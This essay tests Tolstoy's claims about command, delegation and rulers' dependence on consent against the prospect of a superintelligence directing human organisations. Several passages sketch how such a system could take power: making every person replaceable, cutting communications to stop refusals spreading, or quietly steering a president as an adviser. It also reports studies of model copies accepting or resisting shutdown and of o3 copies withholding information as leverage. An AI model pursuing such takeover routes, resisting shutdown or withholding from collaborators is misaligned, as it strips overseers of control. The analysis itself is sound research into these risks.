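Variety is usually easier to handle in bits, where one bit is the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no choice. With varieties measured in this way, *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the rule as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's responses, and V(E) that of the outcomes. K stands for buffering, meaning whatever absorbs disturbances without anyone having to respond, as a thick wall does with changes in the weather. To hold the outcome completely fixed, the regulator and the buffer together must match the disturbances.

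Suppose each man in an army of 600,000 makes one yes-or-no choice a minute, such as whether to advance or stay put, and that every choice is independent and equally likely to go either way. The army's choices then amount to 600,000 bits of information a minute, or 10,000 bits a second. To settle every choice personally, a commander would have to send orders at that rate.

Speech is far too slow for this. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, which summarises a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, people convey about 39 bits a second in each of the 17 languages studied. At that rate, a commander speaking without pause could settle the choices of 2,340 men. But that figure counts the information in the sounds. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper on comparing animal communication with human speech, cites an estimate of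 about 13 bits a second for the words themselves, enough for 780 men. An ordinary one-gigabit data link carries a billion bits a second, or 100,000 times what the whole army needs.

A link only transmits orders, and a commander still has to learn what is happening and decide what to order. In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to the general for eight hours a day, each sending 60 letters a minute at two bits a letter, which comes to 576,000 bits in total. The general can dictate 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits. The reports cover about 6 per cent of what the enemy can do, and the orders could answer less than 4 per cent of it. An artificial mind that could read and write at the speed of its data links would not have this problem.

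Ashby also applied the law to politics, writing that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, however total it looked. Tolstoy would have liked this, but the example shows that the law implies little about whether one man can steer a country. Hitler could not have regulated what every German ate for breakfast, but he did not need to in order to start a war. The law limits how completely someone can control a system, but a given aim may require very little control. If a commander cares only which of eight roads the army takes, the choice contains three bits of information.

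Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law "a limited tautology" that designers of control systems should not mistake for a general truth about the world. That seems fair, because the inequality follows from its definitions. No experiment could refute it, and it cannot be used to work out how much variety a war or an economy contains. Dewhurst worries that people who take it for a general law will overlook better ways of controlling things. Buffering may be one, since an engineer who builds a harbour wall does not have to respond to each wave.

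### Rules, training and the cone

The figure of 10,000 bits a second is right only if soldiers' choices are as unpredictable as coin tosses, but armies spend years training soldiers to be predictable. If training makes each choice 99 per cent predictable, a choice contains only about 0.08 bits, and the whole army produces about 800 bits a second. If soldiers depart from the rule once in 10,000 choices, the total falls to about 15 bits a second, roughly the rate at which one person conveys information in words. So a commander can direct a well-drilled army with very few bits, provided that the drill suits the situation, because the soldiers received most of their instructions years earlier, in training.

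Delegation saves the commander even more work. In Tolstoy's cone, the private soldiers at the base do the stabbing and burning and never give orders. Corporals fight a little less and command a little, and this shift continues up the ranks to the commander in chief, who only commands. If each person directs at most ten others, an army of 600,000 soldiers needs 60,000 corporals, 6,000 officers above them, and about 670 officers in the four ranks above those. A corporal with ten men has to make ten choices a minute, which is easy. The army as a whole therefore has plenty of capacity to direct its soldiers, even though the commander in chief has hardly any.

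Tolstoy concludes from the cone that those who command take the smallest part in the action. This is true, but it is also true of a ship's helmsman, who still steers the ship. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, that the person at the tip can specify almost none of what happens at the base, and the people in between must supply the rest. A few bits are enough for the commander to steer the army if those people serve the commander's aim, but not if they pursue aims of their own.

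At Borodino, Tolstoy's hero Kutuzov gives almost no orders of his own and mostly says yes or no to what others propose. Each answer contains at most one bit. His subordinates think up the options, and if those were all bad, he would have nothing good to approve. Some delegation helped Napoleon in the same battle. When his 102 guns turned out to be too far away, the nearest commander moved them forward against Napoleon's instructions, which served the purpose of the original order.

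The German army developed the same idea deliberately. From the late nineteenth century it trained junior officers to decide for themselves, a practice later known as *Auftragstaktik*. *The Command or Control Dilemma* (Roman 1997), a paper for the US Air Force's Air War College, reports that in the Second World War German officers who had lost touch with their superiors could act without permission if they served the objectives of the command two levels above their own. German troops often counterattacked within 30 minutes of losing a position, while American, British, French and Russian troops usually took hours.

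Rules and training work only in situations that somebody foresaw. When the enemy does something new, soldiers who follow their drill will predictably do the wrong thing, and somebody has to send them new instructions quickly. Delegation copes with surprise much better, but it requires people at every level who are competent and want what the commander wants. A superintelligence in charge of a human organisation could use both methods, as Napoleon and Kutuzov did. Unlike them, it could also send a separate, detailed order to everyone whenever the rules stopped working.

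### What faster communications did to command

Commanders have already had several large increases in capacity, from the telegraph to the satellite. *Command in War* (1985), Martin van Creveld's history from ancient Greece to Vietnam, examines how they used them. According to the bookseller Powell's summary of the book, the telegraph and radio brought their own limitations, and armies improved command less by getting newer technology than by working around the limits of what they had.

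Van Creveld describes the history of war as an endless quest for certainty. Roman reports his view that central control reduces uncertainty at the top but increases it at the bottom, and that decentralised control does the reverse. A general who insists on approving every move knows more about what the army will do next, but the officers at the front know less because they have to wait for orders.

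Considerable evidence suggests that faster communications moved decisions up the chain of command. The Prussian commander Helmuth von Moltke was one of the first to see the value of the telegraph, but he wrote that the most unfortunate commander was one with a telegraph wire attached to his back. General Patton complained of a "terrible temptation to interfere" by radio and telephone. The US army had one radio for every 38.6 soldiers in the Second World War and one for every 4.5 in Vietnam, and officers came back from Vietnam complaining of the "long distance screwdriver", meaning interference by distant superiors. When Rear Admiral Joseph Metcalf led the invasion of Grenada in 1983, he sent his superiors masses of information so that they would leave him alone.

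It worked, which suggests that interference is not inevitable. Roman gives another case from American operations in the Persian Gulf in the 1980s. The commander on the scene and the authorities in Washington saw the same picture of the area, so Washington felt less need to take over. On this evidence, better communications did reduce uncertainty, especially at the top. Whether leaders also took decisions away from their subordinates depended on trust and habit as much as on equipment. In *Command Concepts*, a 1999 report for the RAND research institute, Builder, Bankes and Nordin similarly argue that commanders' ideas matter more to command than their computers and communications systems do.

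Part of the case against central control is that the human brain is limited. Van Creveld calls it a paradox that nothing matters more in war than unity of command, yet one man cannot know everything. A superintelligence might be able to read every report from every unit, so it would have less reason to delegate. It could also explain to each person as much of the plan as they needed, which would reduce uncertainty in the lower ranks. But a centralised organisation depends on its communication links. If an enemy jams or cuts them, units that have always waited for instructions will keep waiting when units used to deciding for themselves would carry on.

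### AI in military command

By the 1990s, transmission was no longer the main source of delay. According to the foreword to Roman's paper, the American-led air forces in the 1991 Gulf War worked from a daily plan that ran to 5,000 pages and took 72 hours to prepare. At 2,000 characters a page and eight bits a character, such a plan contains about 80 million bits. Roman puts the fastest military links of that war at two million bits a second, so one of them could have sent the whole plan in 40 seconds, and nearly all of the 72 hours went into deciding its contents.

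Roman thought this imbalance was general. He wrote that gathering information had become much faster while decision making had hardly sped up since Alexander the Great, because people still had to do it and artificial intelligence was not advanced enough to help. His paper also reproduces estimates by General Gordon Sullivan that seem to contradict this, in which commanders took months to decide in the American Revolution, weeks in the Civil War, days in the Second World War and hours in the Gulf War. Both are probably right, since decisions could come sooner because news and staff work arrived sooner, even if generals thought no faster.

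AI systems can shorten this part of the delay, since they can read reports and draft plans far faster than a human staff can. But they could also make more mistakes in total, even with a lower error rate. Suppose a human staff issues 1,000 orders a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which makes 20 bad orders. An AI system that issued 100,000 orders a day with half the error rate would produce 1,000 bad ones. If an officer spent one minute checking each order, the checking would take about 1,670 hours a day, or the full shifts of more than 200 people. An army that could not spare them would have to check a sample, check only the most dangerous orders, or trust the system.

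A system that gives a thousand bad orders a day might still do less harm than a human staff that gives twenty, if the system detects and reverses most of its mistakes within seconds, since the staff may not learn of an error until the next morning. It can recall a lorry, but it can't reverse an order to fire once the shell has left the gun. Judging such a system therefore requires knowing how long it takes to detect a mistake and how much damage is done by then, as well as the number of orders and the error rate. A superintelligence should make fewer errors in judgement than any present system, but it would still have to act on reports from people and sensors, which are sometimes wrong.

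### The speed of the executor

However fast the commander becomes, the people carrying out the orders remain slow. Suppose news takes ten minutes to reach headquarters, a decision takes thirty, the order takes ten to reach the troops, and they need an hour to carry it out. The cycle lasts 110 minutes. A commander who thought and communicated instantly would cut it to 60, making it less than twice as fast.

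The limit applies to thinking as well as walking. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, describes a survey by Zheng and Meister of how quickly people process information in tasks such as typing, moving and remembering. The rate was typically around 10 bits a second, even in very different tasks. This figure counts only information that changes the result, so it includes which key a typist chooses but not how hard they press it. The paper suggests that wiring more electrodes into the brain may not help people form their next decision faster.

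A superintelligence could partly get around this by addressing everyone at once. Napoleon's orders went down through six ranks, and each rank delayed them and could garble them. A machine with a gigabit link could write to all 600,000 soldiers individually. But if each soldier can act on only about 10 bits a second, the whole army can use 6 million bits a second, which is 0.6 per cent of what the link can carry. Any capacity beyond that is useless unless copies of the mind take over the officers' work or machines replace the soldiers.

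A hundred-word order to withdraw to the next village takes about five microseconds to transmit over the link. The soldier who receives it needs about 25 seconds to read it and perhaps an hour to walk there, and may decide at any point not to go.

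## Dependence on the consent of millions

Tolstoy's third premise concerns the soldier who may decide not to go. His main example, in the first chapter of Book Nine, is a French corporal who agreed to serve a second term. Tolstoy argues that if the corporal and a thousand others had refused, Napoleon would have had too few men for the war to happen, so the corporal's willingness was as much a cause of the war as Napoleon's own decisions.

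### One corporal and a thousand

Tolstoy's argument moves from one corporal to a thousand, but only the thousand could have prevented the war. If one corporal had gone home, the army would have replaced him and marched anyway. Tolstoy shows that the corporals were necessary as a group, but he writes as if it followed that each of them mattered as much as Napoleon.

A better measure of someone's influence is how much the outcome changes when that person alone decides differently. Suppose that each of a thousand soldiers has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to march, independently of the others. About 50 will refuse, and the chance that even 100 will is less than one in a billion, so the army marches. If one soldier changes his mind, the number marching changes by one. If the commander cancels the march, about 950 soldiers who would have marched stay.

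The order has this effect because each soldier learns from it what the others are about to do. A soldier who advances alone will probably die, as will one who deserts alone if his own side catches him, so the safest choice is usually to do what everybody else does. The commander adds almost no strength to the army but gives a thousand separate people the same plan. Tolstoy half concedes this later in the chapter when he writes that people higher on the social ladder have more power over others, but he concludes only that their actions are more obviously inevitable.

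Tolstoy also has an answer to the example of the cancelled march. In the chapters on Borodino, he claims that if Napoleon had forbidden his troops to fight the Russians that day, they would have killed him and fought anyway. If that were true of orders in general, commanders would have very little influence. But he gives no evidence for it, and Japan's surrender in 1945 suggests otherwise. On 15 August, Japanese radio broadcast a recording of Emperor Hirohito announcing the surrender. Millions of troops overseas laid down their arms over the following weeks, although many had expected to fight to the death. Some were surely glad to stop. But a group of officers had occupied the palace grounds the night before to look for the recording, so they evidently thought the broadcast would matter.

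In chapter 2 of *Book Nine*, Napoleon's men consent to more than he asks. He orders a regiment of Polish Uhlans, a kind of light cavalry, to find a ford across the river Viliya. Their colonel begs to be allowed to swim across instead, to show his devotion, and hundreds of riders follow him into the deepest part of the current, although there is a ford a third of a mile away. About forty drown. Napoleon, sitting on a log with a map, hardly looks up, and that evening he awards the colonel the Légion d'honneur. Tolstoy presents this as madness. The episode also shows that the people carrying out an order can spoil it through eagerness as well as reluctance.

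### When refusal spreads

The figure of one in a billion depends on the soldiers deciding independently, and Tolstoy's argument is much stronger when they don't. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the general problem in 1978. Suppose that in a company of a hundred soldiers, one will refuse whatever the others do, another will refuse once one person has, another once two people have, and so on up to a soldier who will refuse only after the other 99. The first refusal sets off the next, and soon all hundred have refused. But if the soldier who was waiting for one refusal waits for two instead, the first soldier refuses and nobody joins him. A survey would find almost no difference in morale between the company that mutinies and the one that doesn't.

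Something like this happened in Petrograd in 1917. On 25 February, by the old Russian calendar, Tsar Nicholas II, at army headquarters, telegraphed an order to end the disorders in the capital by the next day. Troops fired on the crowds on the 26th. On the morning of the 27th, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment, led by a sergeant named Timofei Kirpichnikov, refused to go out again. Other regiments joined them within hours, and Nicholas abdicated on 2 March. His order was clear and sent by the fastest means available, but soldiers had started to expect that their comrades would disobey.

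A leader's power to coordinate people is therefore real but can disappear quickly, because each person obeys partly because they expect others to. A superintelligence that commanded people would have the same weakness, though it could protect itself in some ways that Nicholas could not. It might notice the first refusal within seconds and make a concession, or cut the soldiers' communications before the news spread. It might also know more about each soldier's willingness to refuse than the other soldiers did. But it could not learn the decisions of soldiers who had not yet made up their minds.

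### What happens when a leader dies

Kareev's middle view, that individual wills are neither all-powerful nor impotent, fits these cases well. According to Berlin, Kareev also held that people create social forms, or ways of living together, which then shape everyone born into them. An army is one such form. The corporal of 1812 was already bound by his regiment, his wage and a law against desertion when he considered the invasion.

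This general position is hard to fault, but it leaves a lot of room between "all-powerful" and "impotent". Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tried to measure where national leaders fall in that range. They cite Tolstoy's theory as perhaps the most dismissive view of leaders anyone has held.

A bad economy can bring a leader down, so simply comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading. Jones and Olken looked instead at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because the state of the country might have provoked the killing. Of the remaining 77 deaths, 57 had usable growth figures. For each of these, they compared average growth in the five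 years before the death with average growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death.

The variance of changes in growth around these deaths was 31 per cent greater than normal. If leaders made no difference, it should have been no greater than at other times. When Jones and Olken repeated the test with dates five or six years before the deaths, they found nothing unusual. They estimated that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which would make a country about 16 per cent richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

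Autocrats accounted for the effect. Among them, a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year, and the effect was strongest where there was no legislature or political party to oppose the leader. In democracies, leaders' deaths had no detectable effect on growth. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in 1986, and then grew by 2.4 per cent a year. These were among the most dramatic cases, and in many others growth hardly changed.

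The difference between autocracies and democracies is important for Tolstoy's premise. An autocrat needs just as many people to grow food, collect taxes and serve in the army as an elected president does. If depending on millions of people were what limited leaders, it should limit both about equally. What an autocrat lacks is a parliament or an opposition party that can refuse on behalf of a great many people at once. The results therefore suggest that a leader's need for consent is a serious limit mainly when people have some way of withholding it together. (The democratic result has another possible explanation, which is that successive elected leaders are so similar that replacing one with another changes little.)

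Jones and Olken's results show that leaders can affect economic growth, but not that they can steer it. Mao, for example, presumably did not want China to grow slowly. Their test detects changes in either direction, and on average growth neither rose nor fell after a leader's death. The economists also found no unusual changes in wars around the deaths, but wars are rare enough that their test could easily have missed an effect. The study therefore provides little evidence about the events that interested Tolstoy most.

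In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the same two economists compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, because luck largely decides the outcome once someone has fired a shot or set off a bomb. They counted 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt. Tolstoy could claim part of this result as support, since a gust of wind that makes a bullet miss is the kind of small cause he had in mind. But the gust affects the country's history only because the person being shot at rules the country.

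Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contribution of individual national leaders since 1950 and found that few had a statistically significant effect on growth. *Leader Value Added* accepts that Jones and Olken showed leaders matter in general, but points out that this tells voters little about any particular leader. If economists with decades of data can't tell whether a president helped the economy, the president probably couldn't tell at the time either, and would have had little useful feedback for steering it.

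### Theories of obedience

Many other writers have held that rulers depend on the obedience of the people they rule. In his mid-sixteenth-century *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, the French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has no eyes, hands or feet except those his subjects lend him, so they can defeat him without fighting if they stop supporting him. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume reasoned that because the governed always have the greater force, governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". The American political scientist Gene Sharp put the idea into practical form in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), which lists 198 methods of protest and resistance. Many of them, such as strikes and boycotts, work by withdrawing cooperation.

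La Boétie and Hume explain, better than Tolstoy does in 1869, why people so rarely withdraw their consent. In La Boétie's account, five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more profit under those. This resembles Tolstoy's cone, except that La Boétie describes who gains from the arrangement and Tolstoy describes who gives the orders. Hume wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his ordinary subjects like animals but had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion. On this view, a ruler has to win over perhaps a few thousand people, whom the rest obey out of fear.

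Getting a few particular people to agree is often harder than getting agreement from a large number of interchangeable ones. If a plan needs 50 specific people, and each is independently 95 per cent likely to agree, all 50 will agree only about 8 per cent of the time. If the plan instead needs any 50 people out of a thousand, and each is independently only 10 per cent likely to agree, about 100 will agree on average, and the planner will almost certainly find 50. Napoleon had so many soldiers that he could do without any one of them, although Tolstoy thought that depending on such vast numbers made him weak.

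A single refusal can be decisive when nobody can replace the person who refuses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy was dropping practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, and the submarine's captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. By the usual account, he needed the agreement of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, said no. A superintelligence that wanted to avoid this obstacle would choose plans in which everyone could be replaced. Anyone who wanted to restrain it would give a few well-chosen people a veto that nobody could bypass.

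Critics of Sharp have often pointed out another weakness in theories of obedience. A ruler needs the consent of the people who carry out the orders, and the victims may not be among them. A government that relies on oil revenue and foreign troops can ignore a general strike, and one that wants to expel a minority loses nothing if that minority refuses to work. So a ruler's dependence on consent protects people only as long as somebody needs their cooperation. How far machines could end that need is a question about direct control.

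### Genghis Khan with the telegraph

Tolstoy returned to the subject a quarter of a century later, as a Christian pacifist, in *The Kingdom of God is Within You* (1894). He repeats the Russian writer Alexander Herzen's description of modern government as Genghis Khan with the telegraph, meaning that governments use inventions made for the cooperation of free people to oppress them. Chapter 8 describes four methods by which governments obtain obedience.

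The oldest method is intimidation. Governments present the existing order as sacred and unchangeable, and cruelly punish anyone who tries to alter it. Tolstoy thought railways, telegraphs, photographs and solitary confinement had made this so effective that power, once in certain hands, could not be overturned. The next method is corruption. Governments tax working people and give the money to officials, who grow richer the more submissively they serve.

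Tolstoy calls another method "hypnotizing" the people. It starts in compulsory schools, which teach children the catechism in countries with a state church and patriotism in republics. It continues through processions, monuments, censorship, tobacco and alcohol. The last method is to take young men whom the others have prepared, shut them up in barracks, and drill them to the sound of drums until they become "mere senseless machines". These soldiers make it possible to collect the taxes and carry out the punishments, so the four methods support one another in a circle.

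Evlampiev (2021), in *Ideas, Traditions and “Higher Personalities”*, argues that Tolstoy later reversed almost every main point of the view of history in *War and Peace*. In the novel, Tolstoy holds that only unconscious activity bears fruit and that those who try to understand the course of events are useless. After his religious crisis of the late 1870s, according to Evlampiev, he came to believe that people could consciously direct history towards a known goal, and that a minority of "best people" were leading the way. It is debatable how much of the novel's 1869 argument remains after this reversal.

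Tolstoy's view of consent changes less. In 1894 he still thinks that a government can do nothing unless soldiers and officials are willing to act for it. In *War and Peace* he attributed their willingness to an infinite number of causes, which no one could hope to arrange, but now he traces it to four methods that governments use on purpose. If he is right, rulers can manufacture consent. They still depend on it, as the third premise says, but that dependence no longer shows that they can't steer events.

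However, the chapter does not return to the idea that great men direct events. Tolstoy describes an "unbroken network" of people, from ministers to copying clerks, who share an interest in living at public expense, but no one who directs the whole. The apparatus reliably produces obedience whoever is in charge, which makes it very valuable to anyone who can take it over. A superintelligence that gained control of a working government would not have to persuade millions of people to obey, because most of them would already be in the habit of obeying.

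Tolstoy's remedy is for men to refuse to serve as soldiers. He rejects armed revolt, which he thinks only makes governments more despotic, and calls military service the supreme test, in which each man must choose between Christian teaching and submission to the state. In *War and Peace*, he used the possibility that corporals might refuse to serve to show how little Napoleon controlled, but by 1894 he wanted people to actually refuse. Isolated refusals are still not enough, since the state can imprison fifty men in a thousand and carry on. But the revolution of 1917 shows that he was too pessimistic about overturning such a government, which fell in about a week even though its soldiers had been through the schools, the barracks and the drums.

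All four methods take a great deal of work. In 1989, the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and some 189,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. A superintelligence could read the letters and write the reports itself, so a government that used one would need the consent of far fewer people to watch the rest. But the Stasi's information did not save the state. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the waiting security forces did not shoot. The government had detailed knowledge of the opposition, but it still depended on its own men being willing to fire.

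### Whether intelligence brings authority

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has revived a similar argument in the debate about AI. His essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 16 May 2026) starts with the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Physicists, for example, do not run the world.

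Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and it gives him a lot of authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but Britain, with many people like him, built a global empire. Tolstoy ruled out bodily and moral strength as the source of a ruler's power, and Patel in effect rules out cleverness as well.

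This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would get its way simply because it was intelligent. The definition Patel criticises would make that assumption trivially true, so the assumption would explain nothing. It is less clear that the objection shows a superintelligence would lack power.

One problem is that Patel compares human beings with one another, and they differ much less than a human and a superintelligence would. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball player scores the most points, but it still matters in basketball. Similarly, intelligence might explain little about which politician wins an election but a great deal about why human beings, rather than chimpanzees, hold elections and run zoos.

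The more direct reply is that winning trust is a skill. Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, when the job looked mostly clerical. He used it to appoint officials who owed their careers to him, and within a few years their votes let him defeat better speakers and more original thinkers. This took patience, a good memory for people and a sense of what each of them wanted. These are kinds of thinking, so a superintelligence should be better at them than Stalin was. A reader of Patel's essay replied that an AI could in principle combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's intuitive grasp of people, and could run as thousands of cooperating instances.

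Skill does not produce trust immediately, though, because people usually trust someone for their record, and a record takes time to build. Laws also reserve some authority for humans. A machine cannot become president of the United States, however well it understands voters. Many people might also refuse to follow a machine simply because it is one, a prejudice Napoleon did not face.

A superintelligence could avoid some of this dependence by working through people who already have authority. If a president always followed an AI adviser's recommendations, the adviser would have most of the president's power without holding any office. Soldiers and officials would go on obeying the president without knowing where the orders came from. The arrangement would last only as long as the president kept agreeing, so the AI would need the consent of one person instead of millions. That person would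 be hard to replace, but the AI could study and cater to one person much more closely than it could a nation.

Patel does not deny that AI could seek power, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways" rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. Such firms would obtain people's consent rather than do without it. Employees would work for the wages, customers would buy because of the prices, and neither would have to trust an AI with anything larger. Anyone could refuse, but they would lose money while the firm found another worker or buyer. They would be in the same position as the thousand corporals, with no parliament or union to coordinate them.

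### The pace of institutions

Another version of the premise is about speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They criticise the belief, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, that superintelligence would simply remove the limits set by human and organisational change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) set out an earlier form of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

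The main example is medicine. Enthusiasts expect a superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however fast someone discovers the drug. Much of that time goes into observing what the drug does to the body, which is not a question of consent. But a trial also needs patients to volunteer, doctors to enrol them and regulators to approve the result. Any of these groups can delay the drug, and the regulator can't be replaced the way an army can replace a corporal who refuses to serve.

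Kapoor and colleagues treat the bottlenecks as the starting point of their analysis rather than as permanent, and ask whether people could make drug testing faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers. Their argument is about how soon AI will change society and leaves open how much it eventually will. The delay would only inconvenience an agent that could wait twenty years. Such an agent might also be able to shorten the delay, since intelligence helps with designing a better approval process, although people would still have to adopt the design.

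Competition could further shorten the time organisations take to reorganise around AI. A company that takes ten years to do so may lose its customers to a new one that never had the old departments. Business can therefore change without the agreement of most of the old company's managers. Courts, ministries and regulators rarely face a competitor, so AI will probably change business sooner than government.

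A more troubling reply is that harmful plans often need less consent than useful ones. Curing a disease requires the cooperation of patients, doctors and officials, but breaking into a hospital's computers may require only that one employee open the wrong attachment. Slow institutions therefore hold back the benefits of AI more reliably than they prevent attacks. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by calling for a broad set of defences. Making AI systems pursue the right aims is only one of these, and they describe resilience as the most neglected. For example, a hospital that keeps paper records and can work without its computers for a week is safer even if no one can predict or prevent an attack.

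They also report a growing gap between how well present systems do on tasks where success is easy to check and how well they do on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. Winning the cooperation of an organisation is an open-ended task, because it can take months to find out whether an approach has worked, and the people concerned may hide what they think. AI will probably get good at it later than at mathematics. But nothing in the evidence suggests a limit that greater ability could not overcome, since human politicians learn the skill from fewer examples than an AI could study.

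The hardest question is how much of a state could run without people. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) argues that even artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level AI, does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. If that is right, and if it also holds for a superintelligence, some officials could still refuse. Their number would matter less than their positions. Ten thousand clerks whom the system could bypass would obstruct it no more than one French corporal obstructed Napoleon, but a single official whose signature was irreplaceable might stop it, as Arkhipov stopped his captain.

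## Many copies of one mind

Arkhipov could stop his captain because he was a different person who judged the situation differently. Everyone in Napoleon's army could likewise judge a situation differently from him. Napoleon could give a marshal an order, but not his own understanding of the plan or wish to see it succeed. A superintelligence might be able to give its subordinates both, because they could be copies of itself.

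A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Producing the file takes months and a lot of money, but copying it is quick and cheap, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. The copies start out alike, but each then has its own instructions and its own record of what it has seen and done. An army, by contrast, needs decades to produce an experienced general and cannot copy one.

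If copies of one mind filled every level of Tolstoy's cone, the same mind would both give the commands and do the work. The commanding copy would need to see less for itself, because other copies would be present wherever something was happening. It could also leave most details out of its orders, because each subordinate would fill them in much as it would have. If the copies shared its goals, it might not have to win their consent.

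### Whether copies have one will

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, describes a hypothetical case in which a Claude model starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network. The paper's question is whether they are one agent or seventeen. Their behavior may not settle it, since two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

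The question is easier to answer if we consider goals, information and judgement separately, where judgement means how a mind reasons from the information it has. Two doctors who trained together may share their judgement but have different information, because they see different patients. Two spies who have read the same file may have different goals because they serve different countries. Copies of a model begin with the same judgement because they have the same weights. They share information only if they pass it on, and whether they share goals depends on their training and instructions.

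Instructions can put copies on opposite sides. If a manufacturer and its supplier both use the same model to negotiate, one copy will try to raise the price and the other to lower it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that arise only when AI agents act for different people or hold private information, and points out that the same act can be loyal service to one person and a failure for another. A superintelligence would be unlikely to set its copies against each other like this, but if it told one to get food to the army and another to move the guns, they might still compete for the same lorries.

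Copies also diverge through experience. A copy that had spent six months with a starving regiment would know things that the copy at headquarters did not, and might reasonably disagree with it about whether to advance. If the copies' weights kept changing as they learned, their judgement would diverge too.

Copies can also have identically worded goals and still want different things. If two copies both have the goal "make sure that I am not switched off", each goal protects only the copy that holds it. The goal "finish my task first" has the same effect. Copies agree only if the goal describes an outcome without referring to whoever holds it, such as "the bridge is finished by June", or if each copy counts the others as "me".

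Developers can influence what a model counts as "me". Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on short dialogues in which "I" referred to one thing, such as the model's weights, its goal or the single process that was running. The dialogues expressed no preferences or intentions. Hao and Ho then told each model about a second, identical deployment and asked whether that was also the model. Before training, the models said yes less than 1 per cent of the time. Afterwards the figure was 70 per cent for models that identified with their weights and 80 per cent for those that identified with their goal, but zero for those that identified with the running process.

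The training also changed what the models would agree to. When a maintainer proposed to shut a model down and give its work to an identical copy, models that identified with their goal approved 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent before the training. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers may not predict what a model would do. Still, they suggest that the same original model could be trained either to accept being shut down or to see itself as an individual and object.

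Even an explicit common goal does not guarantee cooperation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of one model in a simple game and told them all to maximise the group's total revenue. Each copy earned money by completing tasks that required information held by other copies. Sending information cost the sender nothing. With perfect play, a group could complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Ten copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent of that number, while ten copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent.

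The o3 copies could play well but did not share. They scored 95 per cent of the maximum when software answered every request automatically, but only 15 per cent when software made all the requests and the copies had to answer them. In 39 per cent of their private reasoning they wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one described a piece as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned like this. A small bonus for each piece sent nearly tripled the o3 group's output, so the copies, like Napoleon's corporals, worked better when they were rewarded.

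These models are from 2025, and the gap between o3 and Gemini suggests that the problem comes from how developers train a model rather than from copying itself. A superintelligence that could choose how to train its copies would presumably avoid the problem. But the experiment shows that being the same doesn't guarantee that copies will cooperate.

Copies that are willing to cooperate may also fail to coordinate. According to *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), a model that plays both roles in a cooperative game often follows incompatible policies in the two roles. Two identical people who meet in a corridor can have the same trouble if both step towards the same wall. Agents that wrote out a single plan for both roles in advance did significantly better, and a superintelligence could do the same.

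### How teams of AI agents perform

Early teams of AI agents often did badly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven systems in which several language models work together, and found failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent. It grouped 14 kinds of failure into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, so the rates are out of date. The causes may have lasted longer, since most failures came from unclear specifications and bad coordination rather than weak models.

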